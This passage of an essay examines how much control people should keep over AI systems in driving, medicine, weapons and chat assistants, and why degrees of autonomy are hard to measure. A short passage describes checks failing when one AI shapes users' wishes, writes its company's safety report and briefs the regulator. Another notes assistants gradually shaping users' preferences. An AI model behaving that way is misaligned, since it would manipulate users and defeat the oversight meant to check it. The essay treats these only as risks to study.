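Agreeing that there should be a limit is easier than keeping to one. Mowshowitz argues that the alternatives to handing over control are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all. He also argues that no AI company has a workable plan. If checking an AI's decisions makes a company fall behind its competitors, it has a reason to check less. A traveller can decide alone how much to leave to her assistant, but companies, and probably governments, would need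 to hold each other to a limit on superintelligence.

### The seven cases compared

No fixed ranking of the five rules would suit every case, because they settle different questions. The interests of affected people help determine whom control is meant to benefit. The user's wishes and the worth of an activity help determine which decisions the user keeps. Stakes and competence help determine at which step control does the most good. The table shows the arrangement that seems easiest to defend in each case, which is not always the one in use.

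| Case | Who holds control | For whose sake | Over which step | Rule that best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The driver, or nobody in the car at level 4 | People in the car and other road users | Driving wherever the car can't do so safely | Competence |
| Everyday and paid tasks | The user, though an employer often chooses the system | Mainly the user | The step that commits her, such as confirming a booking, and any task she would rather do herself | The user's wishes and the worth of doing it oneself |
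| Software agents | The developer, with an automated check to select what she sees | The developer and her customers | Actions that are hard to undo, such as changing the live shop | Stakes and the difficulty of undoing harm |
| Medicine | The doctor for the diagnosis, the patient for the treatment | The patient | Cases where the doctor knows something the software doesn't, and the choice of what treatment should achieve | Competence for the diagnosis, the patient's wishes for the treatment |
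| Decisions about people | A clerk with time and information, and the applicant on appeal | The applicant | Correcting a wrong refusal | The interests of affected people |
| Chat assistants | The user | Mainly the user | Forming her own view before she acts on the answer | The user's wishes, provided she would endorse them on reflection |
| Weapons | The commander and the operator | Civilians, soldiers on their own side and enemies who are surrendering or wounded | Limits on target, area and time, set before launch | The interests of affected people, and the stakes |

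## Why degrees of human autonomy are hard to define and compare

People often treat autonomy as a quantity. For example, a driverless car gives a blind passenger more of it, and a chatbot that picks her opinions would leave her with less. Such comparisons are easy when only one thing changes, but they get harder when someone gains one power and loses another, or when a choice that suits her today makes her less able to choose next year.

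### Two couriers and four powers

Suppose two couriers work with AI. Ana decides which parcels to take and when to finish, but software plans her route and a self-driving van follows it. Ben plans and drives his own route, but his company's software picks his parcels and decides when he may finish. One could compare their control over the work by giving each courier a point for every power they hold, weighted by importance.

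| Power | Ana | Ben | Weights that favour purposes | Weights that favour skilled work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Plan | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Carry out | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the weights that favour purposes, Ana scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and Ben scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. With the other weights, the scores swap. Ana scores higher whenever setting the goal and stopping together have more than half the weight. Facts about the vans or the software can't determine whether they should have that much weight.

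Some comparisons don't need weights. If Cleo has both of Ana's powers and can also plan her own route, she has more control than Ana on any weighting that gives planning some value. One arrangement clearly gives a person more control than another if it gives them at least as much of every power and more of at least one. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

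If a person can either have or lack each of four powers, there are 16 possible arrangements and 120 pairs of them. Without weighting the powers, one arrangement ranks above another only if it includes all of the other's powers and at least one more. Each power is then in both arrangements, in neither, or only in the higher one, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Removing the 16 in which the two arrangements are identical leaves 65 pairs that can be ranked. The other 55 can't be ranked without deciding how much each power counts.

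Degrees of autonomy become harder to compare as more dimensions are added. *Making autonomy an instrument* (Racine, Kusch and colleagues, 2021) breaks autonomy into six abilities: voluntariness, self-control, information, deliberation, authenticity and enactment. Even if a researcher scored each ability only as present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations. If one combination ranks above another only when it includes all of the other's abilities and at least one more, then only 665 of the 2,016 possible pairs, about a third, can be ranked.

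The rule also assumes that people can choose not to use a power they have. If Cleo must plan every route herself, the power comes with extra work, as it would for Formosa's tea drinker if she had to steer her own robot.

Killmister (2018), in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, builds a theory of autonomy on four dimensions:

- Self-definition is how well a person's values, beliefs and goals fit together.
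- Self-realisation is how well she deliberates, forms intentions and carries them out.
- Self-unification is how well her intentions and actions match her values.
- Self-constitution is how far she takes on commitments at all.

A person with clear, consistent values who never gets round to doing what they intend would score well on self-definition and badly on self-realisation.

Mitchell-Yellin, in a review also titled *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, discusses a puzzle about someone who gives up all her values and plans and goes along with whatever happens. She has no commitments, so none of them conflict. Killmister's answer is that her autonomy is undamaged on the other three dimensions but very low on self-constitution. Mitchell-Yellin thinks self-definition should require values that fit together, so having none shouldn't count as success. The puzzle matters to anyone who measures autonomy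 by asking users whether an assistant's choices conflict with their plans, because a user who had stopped making plans would get the best possible score.

### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation and SAE's six because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes, which gives four combinations of high and low.

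| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | A surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts |
| Low human control | A mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, a pacemaker |

Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both human control and automation in complex tasks that people don't yet understand well. He accepts that an airbag needs to be automatic because it has to act before anyone could approve it, and that a pianist needs to stay in control because part of the pleasure of playing is mastering the instrument.

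He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing left an automatic flight control system out of the 737 MAX's manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Pilots can also have too much control, so some jets have a safety lock that prevents them from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

The surgeon can have high control and high automation together because they mostly apply to different things. She decides where to cut, and the robot makes the movement more precise. On a single step, more automation can still mean less control. If the robot decides how deep to cut, the surgeon doesn't, unless she can overrule it. Shneiderman is therefore right that a whole system can have both, but his axis for human control still combines several powers into one number, so Ana and Ben would have no agreed place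 on it.

People comparing degrees of autonomy may not need a single overall measure. Marway (2024), in *How Progressive are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?*, reports that Mackenzie, who describes three dimensions of autonomy, sets different minimum requirements for different areas of life. A citizen needs plenty of opportunities, while a patient making a medical decision mainly needs competence. The purpose of a comparison can likewise determine how much weight each aspect of autonomy gets. A safety inspector comparing couriers has good reason to care most about whether they can stop, and a trade union might care more about who assigns the parcels. Each can rank the couriers for its own purpose, as long as it doesn't present the result as a measure of their total autonomy.

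### Equal status and unequal skill

Describing autonomy in degrees can also suggest that some people's choices deserve less respect. A patient who weighs risks more carefully than another doesn't have a stronger right to refuse an operation, because that right seems to depend only on being a competent adult.

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, explains how people with unequal abilities can have equal status. He defends an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, that equal status rests on a "range property", meaning that a person's capacities fall within a certain range. A driving licence works in a similar way. A nervous driver who passed her test last week has the same right to use the road as a rally champion. If *c* is a person's capacity to make decisions and *t* is the minimum, she has the right to decide when

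*c* ≥ *t*

and the right doesn't grow as *c* rises further. Carter argues that respecting people means not acting on assessments of their basic capacities once they are above the minimum. A doctor who gave a slow thinker's refusal less weight than a quick thinker's would be breaking this rule.

People exercise their capacity for autonomy to different degrees. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) distinguishes having this capacity from successfully exercising it. A hostage can still govern her own life, in the sense that she has the capacity, but her captors prevent her from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) draws a related distinction between basic autonomy, which most adults have, and ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully achieves.

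A threshold and a scale can therefore apply to the same person. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to explain a treatment to two patients, a retired nurse who wants the trial data and someone who needs a short summary with pictures. The hospital can reasonably adapt the explanation to each patient's skill, because that helps both of them use their right to decide. But the difference in skill doesn't justify the hospital accepting the nurse's refusal of treatment and overruling the other patient's.

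This protection covers only people's decisions about their own lives, so a bank may still test whether a clerk can spot wrong credit scores and take the job away from her if she can't.

It is less clear who besides the state must avoid judging people's capacities. One objection to Carter's account is that it would rule out the ordinary judgments people make about each other's abilities. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by distinguishing two versions of the account. In the first, only the state must refrain from such judgments, in its dealings with citizens. In the second, individuals must not judge each other's basic capacities either, and the state must also ignore some less basic ones. A company whose assistant advises millions of people is neither a state nor much like a friend or neighbour.

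Even with a threshold for autonomy, someone still has to compare degrees of it in people near the threshold. For Killmister, self-constitution sets the minimum for being autonomous, but a person can meet some of its requirements and miss others. Severe pain can also make someone temporarily less willing to deliberate, so a patient could fall below the threshold and be above it again a few days later. The best reply is that most adults are far enough above the threshold that their exact position doesn't matter.

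### Choosing well today and over a lifetime

The philosopher Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a competence that people develop, as they might learn to cook. *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory* (Charles, 2006) explains how Meyers distinguishes two forms of it. Episodic autonomy is about what a person really wants to do now, and programmatic autonomy is about how she really wants to live. For example, Jill uses episodic autonomy when she decides not to eat meat tonight. She uses programmatic autonomy if she decides to become a vegetarian after thinking about how that fits the rest of her life.

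Meyers argues that a series of autonomous choices doesn't guarantee an autonomous life. A person can be happy with each decision and still reject the result once she sees it as a whole. Suppose a student who hopes to become a novelist asks an AI to fix one difficult paragraph every evening. Each request is sensible because she has a deadline, and each gives her what she wants that evening. After two years, though, she can't write a difficult paragraph by herself and has moved away from the life she wanted.

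Rubel and colleagues give an example of someone who controls the details of her life but not its overall direction. Bari's family expects her to cook, care for her relatives and obey her husband, though she has a lot of freedom in how she cooks and cares for them. An AI assistant that suggested better recipes would add to that freedom without giving her any say over whether to spend her life this way.

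Sometimes a person can gain one form of autonomy only by losing some of another. Killmister discusses a wife who has made deferring to her husband one of her own values. She scores well on the three dimensions that concern particular commitments and actions, because what she does fits what she believes. But she scores badly on self-constitution, which concerns her autonomy as a whole. Mitchell-Yellin describes her as caught in a "double bind", in which she can raise either score only by lowering the other, presumably because any ambition of her own would conflict with her commitment to defer. If a chat assistant encouraged her to think about a career, it might make her more autonomous overall but less consistent in what she values and does, at least for a time.

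### How help could wear away a skill

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, offer a theory of how the student's problem develops. They distinguish the attention a person can give to her own judgment, which changes over minutes or hours, from the underlying skill, which fades over weeks to years without practice. An hour without the AI can restore the student's attention, but if she has lost the skill, she has to practise to get it back.

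One objection to the worry that AI will weaken human thinking is that people had similar worries about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, yet writing did not ruin human thought. Margondai and colleagues reply that a calculator replaces only arithmetic, while AI can replace judgment. They add that companies often design AI products to keep people using them, and that many of these products adapt to each user. These differences are real, but they show only that the earlier examples may not apply to AI, which falls short of showing that it will do lasting harm.

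Margondai and colleagues also make the testable prediction that a person's unaided skill will hold up fairly well until she has delegated a certain amount, then fall sharply. They call this point the surrender threshold and expect it to vary between people and between areas of skill. Nobody has yet shown that it exists. The Polish colonoscopy study, which they cite, compared only two periods, so it can't show whether a decline is gradual or sudden.

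Averages could hide such a threshold even if everyone had one. Suppose ten people each score 100 on a test until they reach their own threshold, then drop to 50. The thresholds come after 10 hours of delegation, 20 hours, and so on up to 100. Every 10 hours, one more person drops, so the group's average falls by

50 / 10 = 5 points

The average declines steadily from 100 to 50, although nobody's skill declined steadily. To see how each person's skill changes, researchers would have to test the same people without AI at regular intervals.

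The theory allows for recovery, since people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but a doctor whose AI fails during an emergency has no time to relearn. Margondai and colleagues therefore want systems to include a "recovery mechanism". When the person chooses to take over, the AI stops supplying information, gives her time to think and returns the decision to her. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a smaller step, in which she records her own view before seeing the AI's.

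In experiments, similar designs have made people less likely to follow wrong advice, though the designs took more effort to use and people liked them less. No experiment has shown that such a design prevents long-term loss of skill. The student could try the same thing by drafting each paragraph before she asks for help.

A person's life plan need not always take priority over a single choice that conflicts with it. Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, suggests judging autonomy by the conditions in a person's past, present and future, without ruling out any choice because of its content. For the student, that could mean asking whether she knew what she was giving up, whether she endorses it now, and whether she could still learn to write if she changed her mind. If all three are true, she chose to accept the loss of the skill. If Jill the vegetarian asks her shopping assistant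 for bacon, she may have guests or may have changed her plan, and only she can say which.

### Who sets the level

Even with perfect measurements, somebody would have to choose how much control a person keeps. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, which leaves the choice largely to the developer. If the user chooses instead, the system may have influenced her choice, perhaps by recommending its hands-off mode every time a task goes well. If the developer or the state chooses, that raises the old dispute over paternalism, which is about whether others may limit a person's choices for her own good.

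When a person makes a choice, one can ask who chose that person, then who chose the person before them, and so on. A similar regress arises in philosophical theories that count a desire as a person's own only if she endorses it on reflection. Her reflection may be as distorted as the desire, so it seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end.

A regress like this is a problem only if someone has to complete all of it before the first step counts. People can check one thermometer against a second without checking the second against a third, unless they have a reason to doubt the second. Philosophers usually reply in a similar way, adding conditions on how the reflection happens, such as that nothing distorts it, rather than more layers of endorsement. A user who has tried several levels of control, had time to compare them and could easily switch back has met reasonable conditions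 of this kind, so her choice can stand until someone finds a particular fault in it.

An AI system's influence on a person's decisions is not in itself a fault. In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) start from the view that outside influence on people's decisions is inevitable and that good relationships can strengthen autonomy. They argue that a machine that prompts people to reflect could help them, especially if those around them are oppressive. But they acknowledge that it is difficult to say which influences are legitimate.

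One proposal would exclude values that someone acquired in a way that bypassed her judgment, as under hypnosis. Killmister rejects it because it would also exclude much of what people learn as small children. Mitchell-Yellin replies that valuing something takes time, because it involves caring about how the thing fares and responding to reasons. On this view, a hypnotist could instantly implant an urge but not a value. This helps with sudden manipulation, but a chat assistant can influence someone over several years, which gives a planted preference time to become a value.

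Margondai and colleagues suggest a more practical test for whether a preference has grown out of dependence. They use the term "preference inversion" for cases where a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task well enough alone, and denies or plays down the loss. An accountant who lets an AI do her sums but knows she has grown slow at them is just being efficient. A company could check for this by asking users how well they expect to do without the AI and then letting them try.

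The test would miss a user whose skills are intact but whose wishes are not her own. It would also miss what Rubel and colleagues call adaptive preferences. In their example, a good worker whose employer keeps passing him over for promotion decides that the management jobs were unattractive anyway. A user might likewise decide that she never wanted a setting the company doesn't offer, so her satisfaction is weak evidence of autonomy when she had few settings to choose from.

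Setting a default level of human control isn't paternalistic in itself, because every product needs one. A designer is being paternalistic if, for users' own good, she stops them from changing it. The charge doesn't apply if she locks the setting to protect other people, such as a cyclist or a loan applicant.

In practice, the checks can form a circle. Users change the designer's default, a regulator examines what the designer offered, and voters, many of whom are also users, can replace the politicians who oversee the regulator. This works while each of them can find out independently what is going on. It fails if the same AI has shaped the users' wishes, written the company's safety report and briefed the regulator. Adding another check that relies on that AI would not help, because it could have the same faults. The regress is therefore harmless for most everyday settings, but it is a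 serious problem when every check depends on the system being checked.

### An application, a function, a step or a person

Researchers also disagree about what a level should apply to. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out three scales, based on the range of tasks a system performs, the AI's role and the user's role. A program that pays a shop's electricity bill every month with nobody watching would have the lowest level of autonomy on the task scale, because it performs a single automated task, but the highest on the user's role scale, because the shopkeeper can only read the log. The labels are also inconsistent, since "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of one scale and to the user at level 3 of another.

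Averages across steps can mislead as well. Suppose an agent's work has ten steps, and an evaluator scores the user's control over each from 0 to 4. She has full control over nine steps and none over the tenth, which sends the money. Her average is

(9 × 4 + 0) / 10 = 3.6

which looks very safe. Using the lowest score instead would draw attention to the payment, but it would give the agent the same 0 as one that nobody controls at all.

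Assessing human control one application at a time can overlook how many questions a person has to answer across all of them. If someone has 30 applications and each asks her five questions a day, she gets 150 questions. Each developer may have chosen a sensible number, but the total is far more than she can answer carefully.

Assessing autonomy person by person is also imperfect. Racine and colleagues argue that people exercise their abilities only in particular situations, so the same person may decide well at her desk but badly in a hospital bed. A single setting per person would also have been a poor fit for the drivers in the car survey.

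It is probably best to divide a system only where the answer to "who should decide?" changes. An email agent might need one level of human control for filing messages and drafting replies, and another for sending anything to a customer. Dividing it further would add settings without adding any control the user wants. Someone should then count the questions she gets from all her systems combined, because no single developer can see that total.

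### A profile instead of a scale

All this suggests replacing the single level with a profile of several scores. An (2025), in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, proposes one for older people who use AI agents, with questions about four things:

- whether they can direct the conversation
- whether they can change the agent's settings and responses
- whether the agent supports their health goals
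- whether they understand the wider social and ethical implications of using it and are comfortable with them

An 80-year-old man might do well on everything except finding the settings. The designer could see from the profile that this needs fixing, but not from a single average.

A profile works well for the two couriers because it records their different powers without ranking them. It can include a minimum for each score, and a second set of scores a year later would show whether someone is losing a skill. But it doesn't settle who sets the level, since somebody has to choose which scores to include, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding them. Marway thinks that even Killmister's and Mackenzie's accounts leave out too much about people's relationships and the particular forms of oppression they face.

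A single scale is much simpler. Choudhuri and colleagues chose one for their survey of developers because it gave every task one level, which let them compare very different kinds of work. A driver also needs a single answer about whether she may look away from the road, and giving her four scores instead would be dangerous.

Profiles are harder to enforce, too. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), a proposal for classifying robots and AI agents on several axes, includes the warning that such a framework is only as useful as people's ability to apply it rigorously and reproducibly. One of *Beyond Tools and Persons*' own measures, for a machine's place in social life, would combine questionnaires about emotional reciprocity and dependency with statistics about social networks. Two inspectors could easily disagree about the result. If they agree on each of four scores 80% of the time, and their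 disagreements are independent, they agree on the whole profile in only

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

or 41% of cases.

A law could use a profile without weights by setting a minimum for a few powers that inspectors can check with a yes or no. For example, it could require that every courier be able to refuse a parcel and end a round. Ana's arrangement would pass and Ben's would fail, even though Ben might love planning his routes and not mind who picks the parcels. Ana's company would already meet the minimum, so the rule would also give it no reason to let her plan a route.
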